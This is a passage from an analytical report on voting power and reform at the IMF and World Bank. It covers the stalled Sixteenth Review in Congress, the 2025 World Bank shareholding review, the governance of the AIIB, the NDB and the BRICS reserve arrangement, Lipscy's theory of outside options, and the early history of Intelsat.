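| IMF Seventeenth Review, pending | Guiding principles so far | Undecided |

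### The World Bank's 2018 capital increase

At their 2015 meetings in Lima, the World Bank's governors agreed on principles for all later reviews, which would take place every five years, aim for "an equitable balance of voting power" and protect the smallest poor members from losing voting share. The Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025), a progress report to the ministers who oversee the bank, describes how work on a new shareholding formula went on alongside a study of the bank's capital needs. That study led to the 2018 package.

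The package combined a general capital increase, which offers new shares to every member, with a selective one, which offers them only to some. China was due to hold about 4.4 percent of IBRD votes under the 2010 agreement and had 5.85 percent by June 2025. It probably helped that the bank wanted more capital and the countries gaining votes were providing some.

Members have been slow to pay for their shares. By September 2025, more than seven years after the agreement, they had taken up 86.67 percent of the new IBRD shares. The bank's directors heard that the process was complicated and that some governments had tight budgets or other priorities. Poorer countries had also not bought some of their 2010 shares, so this seems to be a recurring weakness of reforms in which each member must pay for its own shares.

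### An equal increase at the IMF

The Fifteenth Review, which members had planned to finish by January 2014, ended in February 2020 with no increase in quotas. Members instead doubled the New Arrangements to Borrow, which gave the IMF more money to lend without changing any member's votes.

Under the Sixteenth Review, the governors approved a 50 percent quota increase for every member on 15 December 2023, thirteen years after the 2010 resolution. Because the percentage is the same for all members, their shares would not change. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million, which is 0.06 percent of the total and carries 0.09 percent of the votes. Once in effect, the increase would bring that quota to about SDR 451 million without changing either percentage. China would still have less than half the quota share that the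 formula gives it.

Junior members benefit somewhat from an equal increase, because quotas are more dependable than borrowed money. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told reporters in April 2026 that she wanted it to have "scary" firepower to ward off crises. But she also said that the IMF was not running out of money, and most of the increase would replace existing credit lines.

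### A second wait for Congress

The United States can block the 2023 quota increases more directly than it could block those agreed in 2010. The 2010 increases needed consent from members with only 70 percent of quotas, but Congress could block them because the governors had tied them to an amendment of the Articles. The 2023 resolution requires consent from members with 85 percent of quotas, measured as of November 2023, and has no link to an amendment. The United States has 17.42 percent, so the other members together have only 82.58 percent.

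By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). A year earlier the IMF had counted only 42 members with 36.65 percent. China, Japan, Germany, India, Brazil and Russia had consented by the 2025 date, but the United States, Italy, Mexico and Argentina had not. US consent alone would have raised the total to 90.2 percent, enough for the increase, while consent from all 58 of the other missing members would still have fallen short of the required share of quotas.

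The agreement also shrinks the New Arrangements to Borrow, and participants holding 90 percent of the commitments must approve the reduction. By the same date, 38 of the 40 participants, holding 83.90 percent, had approved it. The United States holds about 15.5 percent, so it alone can also keep this condition from being met.

With a 70 percent threshold, the increase could have gone ahead in 2025. The US quota share would then have dropped to about 12.8 percent, and the United States would have lost its veto until Congress acted. The 85 percent rule prevents that, but it also makes all the other members wait for Congress.

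The members' original deadline was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has extended it four times, by six months each time, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) gives the latest date as 15 November 2026. An extension takes only a majority of the votes cast. The other members can therefore keep the agreement alive for as long as they like, even though they cannot complete it. A fifth extension was much the likeliest outcome in November, but it was still unclear in early December whether the board had granted one. The IMF can be slow to publish these decisions, and its paper on the first extension came out four months late. (Each extension also covers two members that have still not consented to their increases from 2010.)

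Partisanship explains this delay less well than it explains the first. Janet Yellen, President Biden's Treasury secretary, supported the increase, and so does Scott Bessent, her successor under President Trump. The Trump administration asked Congress for the increase, and Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026, but Congress left the increase out of the spending law for the 2026 fiscal year. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that some Republicans thought the agreement favoured China, because members had also promised to change quotas later in ways that would give large emerging economies more influence.

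The administration asked for the IMF authorisation again in its 2027 budget request, in an item Lawder and Shalal found "deep within an appendix". House appropriators left it out again, as the Center for Global Development noted. Their bill also directed the United States to oppose any lending to China by the development banks. The full House passed its spending bill in July, but the two chambers had not agreed on a final version by the autumn. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). Congress could attach the IMF authorisation to the next spending law, as it did to approve the 2010 reform.

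Cost is a weak objection this time, because the United States would mostly be moving money from the New Arrangements to its quota, with no budget outlay. Critics could fairly repeat their earlier objection about losing control over how the money is used. But this agreement moves no votes and has still waited almost three years under presidents of both parties, which makes it hard to treat the first delay as a one-off. Both delays involve an agreement that cannot take effect unless Congress acts on a subject few voters care about.

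The delay has done the IMF little harm so far. In the meantime it is relying on loan agreements with individual countries, and by October 2025, 36 of the 42 lenders had extended theirs. The loss of the other six had reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2 percent. Most of the extended agreements will lapse at the end of 2027 if the quota increase has not taken effect by then, and the IMF may have to ask those lenders for more time. The lenders will have some leverage then, though the BRICS did not use theirs in 2015. China's central bank is the second-largest lender in this group, with SDR 15.6 billion, and the United States is not part of it.

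### China's share and the Seventeenth Review

Some members of Congress want to limit China's gains in advance. The *China Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, a bill by Republican representative Pete Sessions, would require the United States to vote against a quota increase for any country with certain exchange rate practices. An early draft, which House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) posted online, applied to the IMF's ten largest shareholders. According to Congress Docket (2026), a site that tracks legislation, the committee approved the bill 32 to 20 and sent it to the full House in June.

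The bill matters because a US vote against China's increase would be final. The bill would largely close off for China the route that looked promising in 2015, a separate increase that the administration could support without asking Congress. But according to the legislation tracker PRIA, the president could waive the rule in the national interest, and it would expire after seven years.

Another bill, summarised by congress.wiki, would make the United States oppose a larger Chinese quota for a year after any finding that China manipulates its currency. In February 2025 the House debated a bill on the renminbi's role in the SDR, and French Hill, who chairs the committee responsible, called it important "to limit China's influence" at the IMF (Congressional Record, 2025). Many such bills never become law, but they suggest that a future agreement giving China more votes would meet stronger resistance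 in Congress than the equal increase has.

The other members have put off realignment until the Seventeenth Review. In April 2025 they decided to proceed in stages, starting with general principles. The IMF's ministerial steering committee endorsed these, called the Diriyah Guiding Principles, in April 2026.

The text published by the IMF (2026) has eight principles, and those on votes and seats serve competing interests. Quota shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", which favours China. They should also protect the poorest members and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, in a single review. That limit favours members that would otherwise lose share. Any change to the Executive Board should start from its 2025 composition, which helps to secure both Africa's newest seat and Europe's older ones.

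The principles contain no figures or timetable, a step back from 2009, when the G20 at least named a number of percentage points to shift. The IMF's Articles call for a general review at least every five years, so the Seventeenth is due by December 2028. Members have also agreed to work on a new quota formula, but the formula review they promised in 2010 did not produce one.

The last principle is that all members should carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner", which is clearly aimed at the United States. In October 2025 the steering committee had called for approval of the Sixteenth Review "with no further delay" (IMF 2025), and it used the same words six months later. Bretton Woods Project (2026) pointed out that members were endorsing a guide to the next review while the United States, their largest shareholder, had yet to ratify the last one.

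The US position allows realignment in theory but makes it difficult in practice. The US Treasury accepts that shares should reflect members' places in the world economy, but says that any realignment "must be underpinned by a new quota formula". *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that Bessent repeated in October 2026 that he was seeking Congress's approval for the Sixteenth Review. He also said that the IMF had enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needed more.

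Members have usually realigned quotas while increasing them, because that lets some members' shares fall without anyone's quota being cut. If quotas should rise only when the IMF is short of money, and it isn't short, the next review could easily end like the Fifteenth. Saying that the IMF has enough money also makes it harder to persuade Congress that the pending increase is urgent.

### The World Bank's 2025 review

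The World Bank has an advantage over the IMF here, since its members already agree on a formula. The Dynamic Formula calculates what share of the IBRD each country ought to hold. Before a final adjustment, it works like this:

calculated share = 0.80 × share of world GDP + 0.20 × share of contributions to the International Development Association (IDA)

As at the IMF, GDP is a blend of two measures, and the formula applies a compression factor last. Suppose a country produces 10 percent of world output and has made 2 percent of the contributions. Its share before compression is 8.4 percent, and doubling its contributions would raise that to 8.8 percent. A poor country that produces 0.05 percent of world output, borrows from IDA and contributes nothing to it gets 0.04 percent.

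The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) applied the formula to all 189 members. It found 45 countries under-represented, with 47.5 percent of the shares, and 144 over-represented, with the other 52.5 percent. Directors then looked at 17 simulations of possible changes. Ten issued new shares, six redistributed shares that members had not taken up, and one raised basic votes from 5.55 to 8 percent of the total.

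None of the options for new shares or basic votes had enough support. The directors also discussed several changes to how the bank runs its board and picks its president, and these failed too.

| Proposal | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New shares for selected members | 75% | Not enough support |
| More basic votes | 85% | Not enough support |
| A second alternate director for the largest constituencies | 85% | Not enough support |
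| An Executive Board with no appointed directors | 85% | Not enough support |
| A double majority to appoint the president | 85% | Not enough support |
| A fourth chair for sub-Saharan Africa | 80% | Not enough support |
| Training, secondments and analyst posts | No special majority | Recommended |

The committee's report does not name the countries that objected, but the voting thresholds narrow the possibilities. The United States can by itself block an increase in basic votes, but not new shares. Even if it opposed new shares, members with about another 9 percent of the votes must also have opposed them or declined to support them. These could have been Japan and some European countries rather than borrowers. The shortfall in support is not surprising, because the 45 under-represented countries would need backing from members with more than another quarter of the votes, all of them countries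 whose shares are too large under the formula.

Two of the failed proposals would only have given the World Bank's members what the IMF's members already have. The IMF's 2010 reform ended its largest members' right to appoint their own directors, and the IMF allows large constituencies a second alternate director. Another failed proposal was to choose the World Bank's president by double majority, as other development banks do. A double majority normally requires a candidate to have the support of most member countries as well as most of the votes, so it would have given small countries a real say over a post that has always gone to an American.

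What the directors did agree on was a package of "voice" measures, which they wanted to be neutral for the bank's budget:

- Training for directors and their advisers.
- Five more places, once the bank finds the money, on a programme that brings officials from borrowing countries to Washington for six months. This would take each group to 35.
- A permanent research analyst for each director who represents 20 or more countries, after a successful pilot.
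- A board working group on low-income countries, and regular informal meetings between their representatives and senior managers.
- A written record of the improvements made when the bank chose its president in 2023, such as asking the candidate for a vision statement.
- Better access to the bank's ministerial meetings for the largest constituencies, and partnerships with think tanks in developing countries.

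Some of these measures could be useful. A director who speaks for more than 20 governments has too much to read, and an analyst may help those governments more than another tenth of a percentage point of votes. The working group could also matter, because low-income countries now hold only 2 percent of IBRD votes, down from 3.84 percent under the 2010 agreement, though much of the fall probably reflects countries growing out of the low-income category. But none of the measures lets a junior member pass or block anything it could not before.

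The 2020 review had ended the same way, with no change to shares and a recommendation to prepare better for 2025. The bank then updated its data every year, trained directors' staff and built a tool for testing different allocations. After the second failure, the directors plan to consider how to strengthen preparations for 2030. Poor preparation was probably not the problem, since members had an agreed formula and a clear list of misaligned shares but still could not agree to act on them.

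### Does gradual change protect the poorest?

In November 2024 the IMF enlarged its Executive Board from 24 directors to 25 to give sub-Saharan Africa a third seat, as the World Bank had done in 2010. The new seat added nothing to Africa's votes, but it cut the number of countries each director has to represent. It also shortens each country's wait for a turn as director, from 45 years to 30 if all the countries rotate equally. Luongo found that a seat affects the terms of a country's loans, which suggests that the change has some value.

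Seats may be a better aim than votes for the poorest members, because a realignment based on economic size would mostly benefit large economies. Applying the IMF's formula strictly would cut the combined quota share of its 48 poorest members, and the Dynamic Formula is no better for them, since it rewards output and donations. The risk of such losses is the best argument for moving slowly, because small steps give members time to agree on safeguards. A country like Ethiopia is better off with a review that changes nothing than with one that takes votes away.

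But protecting the poorest doesn't require slow change for everyone else. Keeping those 48 members at their current share would take about 0.6 percentage points of quota from the others, while China alone is 8.2 points below its calculated share. A World Bank rule already protects all low-income countries, and lower-middle-income countries that hold less than 0.4 percent of the shares. All but the first three of the 17 simulations in the 2025 review applied that protection, and they failed anyway. The proposal to raise basic votes, which would have directly helped the smallest members, also failed.

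Gradual change mainly protects richer members that hold more than the formula gives them, such as Japan at the IMF. The World Bank's own report gives a different reason for small steps, which also supports adjusting shares often: they stop gaps from growing until they are too hard to fix. The 2010 reform raised China's voting share at the IMF by about 2.3 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take three or four more reforms, and the IMF's members have not agreed on one since.

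## What did emerging economies gain by founding their own banks?

While the US Congress was holding up the 2010 IMF reform, emerging economies founded three institutions. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the New Development Bank (NDB) lend for railways, power plants and similar projects, as the World Bank does. The BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement does a small part of the IMF's job by committing Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa to lend each other dollars in a crisis. All three gave their founders an outside option, meaning something they could get by leaving or bypassing an older institution.

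The figures for the two banks in this table come mainly from the AIIB's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the New Development Bank's *Investor Presentation* (2026).

| | AIIB | NDB | BRICS reserve arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty signed | June 2015 | July 2014 | July 2014 |
| Start | January 2016 | July 2015 | July 2015 |
| Headquarters | Beijing | Shanghai | None |
| Size | $100 billion of capital, a fifth of it paid in | $53.4 billion of capital, a fifth of it paid in | $100 billion of promises, none of it paid in |
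| Members in 2026 | 111 approved | 10 | 5 |
| Lending approved so far | About $70 billion for over 360 projects | About $43 billion for about 140 projects | Lends only in emergencies |

Both banks are still small compared with the World Bank. In July 2026 the NDB owed its lenders and bondholders $21.0 billion, about a fifteenth of what the IBRD had owed a year earlier. The AIIB has about 750 staff, according to its fact sheet, while *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu 2026) puts the World Bank's staff at 20,000. The AIIB also offers no cheap loans to the poorest countries, so it cannot replace the International Development Association.

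The BRICS ran the New Development Bank (NDB) alone until 2021, when Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates joined. Egypt followed in 2023 and Algeria in 2025. Uzbekistan became the tenth member in June 2026, as Fernández (2026) reported in *Iran Says It Will Join the BRICS Bank*. The newcomers have borrowed very little so far. The five founders accounted for 99 percent of the bank's $35.6 billion portfolio at the end of 2025, and Bangladesh for the rest, according to the NDB's *Reflecting on the First Golden Decade* (2026).

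The World Bank attaches most of its policy conditions to loans that support a government's general budget, while the NDB mainly finances projects. The loans "without policy conditionalities" that the NDB advertises are therefore a smaller gain for borrowers than they sound.

### The US campaign against the AIIB

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the AIIB in 2013, and the Obama administration urged its allies to stay out. Political scientist Tamar Gutner writes in American University's *If US Attempts World Bank Retreat, AIIB Could Step In* that the US worried China would use the bank to gain influence in Asia without applying strong environmental and social standards.

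The campaign failed. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. Australia and South Korea also joined. In all, 57 countries signed up as founders. Canada joined later, leaving the United States and Japan as the only G7 countries outside.

European governments argued that they could influence the AIIB better from within. China's concessions give this argument some support. Its negotiators reduced China's voting share, promised to follow international standards and recruited experts from the older banks. Natalie Lichtenstein, a former World Bank lawyer, played a leading part in designing the bank's founding treaty. But China might well have offered much of this anyway, since it wanted many members and a bank that investors would trust.

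Concern about Chinese control has continued. Canada froze its ties with the AIIB in June 2023, after the bank's Canadian head of communications resigned and accused it of being under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. An internal review found no evidence for the allegation, but it was unlikely to settle the matter because the bank was investigating itself. No other member froze its ties.

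### Did the stalled reform cause the new banks?

A common explanation for the new banks is that emerging economies lost patience with the IMF and the World Bank. In an interview for U.S.-China Nexus' *The State of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2024), the political scientist Jing Qian pointed out that reform of the older institutions had often stalled, partly because of US domestic politics. Founding a new bank gave countries such as China, India and Turkey a say in its rules from the start. *AIIB*, a study of the bank's lending by Wang, Tang and Guo, cites earlier statistical work showing that countries under-represented in the older institutions were more likely to join.

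The dates fit this explanation only partly.

| Date | New institutions | IMF reform |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A Chinese think tank suggests an Asian infrastructure bank | The G20 promises a realignment |
| December 2010 | | The IMF's governors adopt the reform |
| March 2012 | BRICS leaders take up the idea of a development bank | The first deadline is still seven months away |
| October 2012 | | Members miss the deadline |
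| 2013 | The BRICS announce their bank, and Xi proposes the AIIB | |
| January 2014 | | Congress leaves the reform out of a spending law |
| July 2014 | The BRICS sign the NDB and reserve treaties | |
| June 2015 | Founders sign the AIIB treaty | |
| December 2015 | | Congress approves the reform |

Both banks were conceived before anyone knew that Congress would take five years to approve the IMF reform, but the delay may have helped turn those ideas into treaties. The BRICS signed their two agreements at Fortaleza, Brazil, only four months after Senate leaders dropped the reform from the Ukraine bill, and they complained in the summit declaration that it had still not taken effect.

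A bigger problem with blaming the IMF delay is that the AIIB and the NDB do the World Bank's work, and Congress had approved the World Bank's reform in 2011. If the delay had been the main cause, the founders should have put most of their effort into an alternative to the IMF, but the reserve arrangement is much the weakest of the three institutions. The small size of the agreed reforms is a better explanation than their lateness. Even with everything it was promised in 2010, China would have had about 4.4 percent of the votes at the IBRD.

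The founders' official statements hardly mention votes. In both banks' treaties, they describe a shortage of money for infrastructure and promise to complement existing lenders. Dilma Rousseff, the NDB's president and a former president of Brazil, writes that its members founded it "not as a reaction to existing models", although she calls for a more representative financial system in the same message. These statements are weak evidence that votes did not matter, because governments rarely write grievances into a treaty, particularly grievances against an institution they hope to work with.

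Infrastructure money was scarce, and the AIIB puts Asia's needs at $3 trillion a year. But the shortage alone does not explain why China founded a new bank instead of lending the money itself or paying more into the World Bank. Pre-emptive rights help explain why it did not pay more into the World Bank, because they kept China from simply turning its savings into votes there. A new bank let China both lend for infrastructure and gain votes with its savings.

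China also had reasons that other emerging economies did not share. Xi proposed the AIIB in the same year that he launched the Belt and Road Initiative, a large programme of Chinese-financed infrastructure abroad. Chinese builders and steelmakers needed foreign customers as growth slowed at home. According to Wang and colleagues, China also benefits from the AIIB because lending through a bank with many members looks less political than lending directly.

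The treaties are mixed evidence for the industrial motive. The AIIB does not restrict where borrowers buy goods and services, so Chinese companies have to compete for its contracts. The NDB normally requires borrowers to buy from member countries, which favors those countries' companies, and China has by far the largest manufacturing industry of any member.

Resentment over votes also cannot explain why some members joined the AIIB. Belgium and Saudi Arabia joined even though they had more votes in the older institutions than their economies justified.

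The stalled reform probably sped up a plan that China had other good reasons to pursue. If Congress had approved the IMF package in 2012, China would still have had only 6 percent of the IMF's votes and would have wanted a development bank for much the same reasons. The reserve arrangement is the most likely of the three to have been created because of frustration with the IMF.

The BRICS also kept asking for more votes at the IMF after founding their own institutions. In a joint statement in July 2025, the BRICS (2025) called a realignment of IMF quotas urgent and described their reserve arrangement as a complement to the IMF.

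### Who controls the new banks?

China can veto the AIIB's most important decisions, much as the United States can at the IMF. The *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) require these decisions to win three quarters of all votes, cast by at least two thirds of the members. China gave up some votes to reassure other countries, but kept enough for a veto. It started with 26.06 percent, which the Center for Global Development noted was slightly more than the 25 percent it needed, and it still has over 26 percent.

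| | AIIB | NDB | IBRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes divided equally among all members | 12% | None | 5.55% |
| Largest voting share | China, about 26% | Five founders, 18.72% each | United States, about 16% |
| Needed to increase capital | 75% of votes and two thirds of members | Two thirds of votes and four of the five founders | 75% of votes |
| Choosing the president | 75% of votes and two thirds of members | Election, with the post rotating among the founders | Simple majority of votes |
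| Can one member block a capital increase? | Yes, China | No | No |

China's veto at the AIIB is broader than the US veto at the World Bank, because it also covers capital increases and the choice of president. Both AIIB presidents so far, Jin Liqun and his successor Zou Jiayi, had been vice ministers of finance in China. Ordinary decisions need only a majority of votes cast, so China cannot block them alone.

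The NDB's five founders agreed to subscribe $10 billion each and hold equal votes, although South Africa's economy is dozens of times smaller than China's. The *Agreement on the New Development Bank* requires two thirds of the votes and the support of four of the five founders for major decisions, such as admitting a member, so any two founders can block such a decision but one alone cannot.

The two arrangements suit different countries. According to the New Development Bank's comparison of capital shares, some of its founders hold a larger share there than elsewhere.

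| Founder | Share of NDB capital (%) | Share of AIIB capital (%) | Share of IBRD capital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.72 | 30.50 | 6.16 |
| India | 18.72 | 8.57 | 3.14 |
| Russia | 18.72 | 6.69 | 2.92 |
| Brazil | 18.72 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| South Africa | 18.72 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

South Africa gained the most formal power for its size. Its share of the NDB's capital is 24 times its share of the IBRD's, but it had to contribute as much capital as China. Brazil and South Africa have almost no formal power at the AIIB, so of the two banks, only the NDB gives them real control.

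Later members of the NDB do not share this equality. The founders must keep at least 55 percent of the votes between them, and no later member may have more than 7 percent. The five that have joined so far together hold 6.4 percent. Three founders can outvote everyone else on ordinary matters, and four can pass major decisions without any votes from newer members. The president must also come from a founding country. The BRICS wrote permanent privileges for founders into the NDB's treaty after complaining for years about an institution whose founders kept control as the world changed.

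The AIIB's members have pre-emptive rights when it raises capital, as the World Bank's do. A special increase for one member needs a supermajority, and China has enough votes to block it. India's economy is growing faster than China's, so India could eventually have the same complaint about the AIIB that China has about the World Bank.

### What does a small AIIB member gain?

A small country has a larger share of the votes at the AIIB than at the World Bank, but still a very small one. If all 111 approved members complete their membership, each one's basic votes will come to about 0.11 percent of the total, compared with 0.03 percent at the IBRD. Each founder also has 600 extra votes, worth about another 0.05 percent. A small founder such as Nepal will therefore have about 0.16 percent before counting the votes from its shares, roughly five times what basic votes give it at the IBRD. According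 to Lichtenstein, who became the AIIB's first general counsel, these two kinds of votes reduce the portion of voting power that depends on shareholding to less than 90 percent.

The requirement for two thirds of the members is probably worth more. Any 38 of the 111 could block a capital increase or the election of a president, however few shares they owned. The World Bank has no such rule for either decision. Small members would have to organise a large group to use this power, and they could block a decision but not choose the outcome.

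AIIB directors can also represent small members more accurately because, unlike IMF directors, they may cast each country's votes separately. If Bangladesh shared an AIIB director with India, that director could vote yes for one country and no for the other.

However, the AIIB's board gives small members fewer chances to influence its work. It has only 12 directors, and three of them represent the 58 members from outside Asia and Oceania, including 22 African countries. Directors do not live in Beijing, and the board lets the president approve some projects. These arrangements make the bank cheaper to run and may keep large shareholders out of routine lending decisions, but they weaken the informal access that seems to make a World Bank or IMF seat valuable.

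The other members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank can together block China's choice of president, but no coalition of them can change the capital or replace the president without China. Fair Observer's *China's Grip Tightens on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that their influence is only symbolic.

### Does AIIB lending favour China's partners?

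Countries may care more about getting loans than about having votes. If China used the AIIB to reward its friends, countries close to China should borrow more. Wang and colleagues tested this using 273 approved and proposed loans worth $55.9 billion, from January 2016 to August 2024. They left out loans to China and projects covering several countries.

Countries with weaker economic ties to China were more likely to receive a loan, and their loans were larger. For each percentage point of GDP by which a country's trade with China was lower, its chance of getting a loan the following year was about 1.4 percentage points higher, and its loans were about $4 million larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that China uses the bank to build relationships where its existing business is weak. Alternatively, countries with plenty of Chinese money may have less need to apply.

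The evidence for political favouritism is weaker. Countries that voted with China at the UN were more likely to get loans when UN votes were the only measure of closeness. That link disappeared in a fuller test that included all the political and economic measures together, though more authoritarian governments were still somewhat more likely to borrow. The economic results also weakened in this test. The link between trade and getting a loan was no longer statistically significant, and the link between trade and loan size barely remained so. With only 246 country-year observations and several overlapping measures, the study cannot separate these influences very well.

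The AIIB seems to lend mainly to large countries with a lot to build, rather than to China's allies. Population was one of the strongest predictors of who borrowed. India, which has a long-running border dispute with China, received the most, $10.3 billion for 47 projects. Indonesia received $5.1 billion and Turkey $4.5 billion. India and Turkey are also among the larger shareholders, and Qian thinks Turkey benefits because it was badly under-represented in the older development banks.

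### The limits of independence

The reserve arrangement depends on the IMF by design. Under the BRICS treaty that created it, a country can draw only 30 percent of its maximum without an IMF programme. For the other 70 percent, it must have an IMF loan with conditions and be meeting them.

| Member | Promised ($ billion) | Most it can draw ($ billion) | Available without an IMF programme ($ billion) |
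|---|---|---|---|
| China | 41 | 20.5 | 6.2 |
| Brazil, Russia and India, each | 18 | 18.0 | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 5 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Steil and Walker, in *Is the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement a Substitute for the IMF?*, call the sums in the last column "chicken feed" compared with what Russia and Brazil have borrowed from the IMF in past crises. Countries can draw even these sums only if they meet their obligations to share data with the IMF and let it review their economies.

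Countries unhappy with the IMF gave it so much control over their alternative because they would also be the lenders, with China potentially the largest, and lenders want some assurance of being repaid. Leaving the conditions to the IMF also spares China from having to demand spending cuts in Brazil or India. The five governments can raise the 30 percent limit, but only by consensus, so any creditor among them can block an increase.

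The AIIB also relies heavily on the older banks. It has cofinanced more than 130 projects with them, including 56 with the World Bank that account for $13.6 billion. According to Zhu, other development banks lead over a third of its portfolio, and the AIIB relies on them for joint checks on the projects. The World Bank ran the AIIB's treasury operations at first. The AIIB has helped the World Bank too, agreeing in 2023 to guarantee up to $1 billion of IBRD loans, which let the IBRD lend more. This cooperation allowed a small, new bank to grow quickly, but it is hard to call the AIIB an alternative to the World Bank when so many of its loans depend on World Bank staff.

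Both banks need investors, too. The AIIB filed with US securities regulators in 2020 so that it could sell bonds in the United States, which is not a member. About 63 percent of the NDB's outstanding borrowing is in dollars and 32 percent in renminbi. The NDB is trying to lend more in its members' own currencies, which made up 46 percent of the amount it approved in 2025. But most of that was in renminbi, which helps Chinese borrowers more than Brazilian or South African ones.

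Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both banks put new business with Russia on hold, even though Russia was a founder of both and had nearly a fifth of the NDB's votes. No country imposing sanctions on Russia had a vote at the NDB, but the bank relied on dollar investors and Western credit ratings, so it could not easily ignore the sanctions. In May 2026 the rating agency Fitch was still referring to the NDB's progress in "re-establishing" its record of selling dollar bonds.

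In 2025 the NDB approved new loans for Bangladesh and for every founder except Russia. Petrov and Boikov (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Russia was dissatisfied with the bank and that Western sanctions had slowed some of its projects. The NDB still held its 2026 annual meeting in Moscow. In October, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform republished a report that lending to Russian projects might resume in 2027, five years after it stopped.

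## When does a dominant member give ground?

Founding new banks gave emerging economies somewhere else to borrow, but it did not oblige the United States to give them anything in the older institutions. A dominant member that faces a rival institution can ignore it, punish the countries that join it, or make concessions. The most valuable concession is votes, because once given they can rarely be taken back. The dominant member gives up less by offering better terms, such as loans with fewer conditions, and least by offering symbolic recognition, such as adding China's currency, the renminbi, to the basket of currencies that sets the value of the SDR.

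### Lipscy's theory of outside options

In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy draws on the economics of competition between firms to explain why some institutions redistribute influence faster than others. In some policy areas, a dissatisfied member can easily get what it wants elsewhere, so it can credibly threaten to leave or redirect its money. The other members then have a reason to give it more influence. In areas with no good alternative, such threats are not credible, and an institution can keep an outdated distribution of votes for decades without losing any members.

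Development aid has many competing providers, since governments, charities and regional banks can all build a road or a clinic. Lending in a financial crisis, by contrast, favours a single institution with nearly universal membership, because the lender has to monitor the whole world's finances and find very large sums at short notice. It also has to impose unpopular conditions, which governments would rather leave to an international body than demand from each other. The theory therefore predicts that voting shares will shift faster at the World Bank than at the IMF.

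The two institutions make a good test because they are otherwise so similar. In *Explaining Institutional Change*, an article on the same theory, Lipscy treats their membership and internal rules as identical and finds that bargaining over influence has still "diverged sharply".

Japan is the main example. In the early 1980s it had the world's second-largest economy and wanted votes to match, along with more Japanese staff and more respect for its ideas about development. It threatened to withhold money from both institutions unless it got what it wanted. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but IMF members only agreed in 1990 to move it up to second place, level with Germany. The threat was more convincing at the World Bank because Japan could easily spend the money on its own aid programme instead. It had no such substitute for the IMF. When it proposed an Asian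 monetary fund in 1997, the United States and the IMF opposed the idea, and the proposal failed.

The two institutions' rules differ slightly, which makes the comparison less reliable than it looks. The World Bank's lower threshold for raising capital should make change easier there regardless of competition, while its pre-emptive rights should make it harder. These effects may roughly cancel out.

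### Does the theory fit China?

China's record supports Lipscy's theory only in part. China has a slightly larger voting share at the IMF than at the IBRD, and it gained about twice as much at the IMF in the reforms agreed between 2006 and 2010. Under the theory, one would expect the reverse. A likely reason is that the IMF needed Chinese money after the 2008 crisis. China could bargain by withholding that money, even though it had no other institution to turn to.

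The years since 2010 fit better because China has gained votes at the World Bank, through the 2018 capital increase, but not at the IMF.

Vestergaard and Wade object that votes have barely moved at the World Bank either. A report from the Danish Institute for International Studies, DIIS (2014), found that developed countries' voting shares in both institutions rose relative to their share of world output between 2009 and 2014, because their votes fell a little while their share of output fell faster. On this evidence both institutions are rigid, and the World Bank is at best the less rigid of the two. This objection weakens Lipscy's comparison less than it weakens the hope that competition alone will bring votes into line with economic weight.

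Politics is a more serious problem for the theory. According to INET's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck* (2025), the United States considers any meaningful increase in China's shareholding unacceptable, and many European governments quietly go along with it. Japan was a close US ally when it won its votes. If the United States gives ground to allies and resists rivals, Japan's success at the World Bank is weak evidence of what China can expect there. The difference between Japan's progress in the two institutions is still informative, because Japan was a US ally in both cases.

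Threats to leave can also fail. Lipscy recounts that Brazil quit the League of Nations after members refused it a permanent seat on the League's council in 1926 and offered it a "semi-permanent" one instead. Brazil never got the seat and never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in 1984 because it paid the largest share of the budget and was often outvoted. Serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. A member that leaves saves its money but gives up its vote on any reform, so threatening to leave is often more useful than leaving. Large contributors also have outside options, as the UNESCO case shows, and theirs are usually better than those of small members.

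### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

The United States gave up far more in Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global communications satellite system. The US share of the votes fell from a clear majority to about a quarter, which is why one proposal for a joint AI project takes Intelsat as its model.

Eleven countries signed the founding agreements on 20 August 1964. Members' telephone authorities or companies bought shares in the satellites, and each had votes in proportion to its share. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. Comsat held 61 percent and also managed the system. Western European countries held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan held the other 8.5 percent. Negotiators based these shares mainly on forecasts of international telephone traffic.

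As new members joined, existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could take no more than 17 percent in total. The US share, initially 61 percent, could therefore never fall below 50.6 percent (83 percent of 61).

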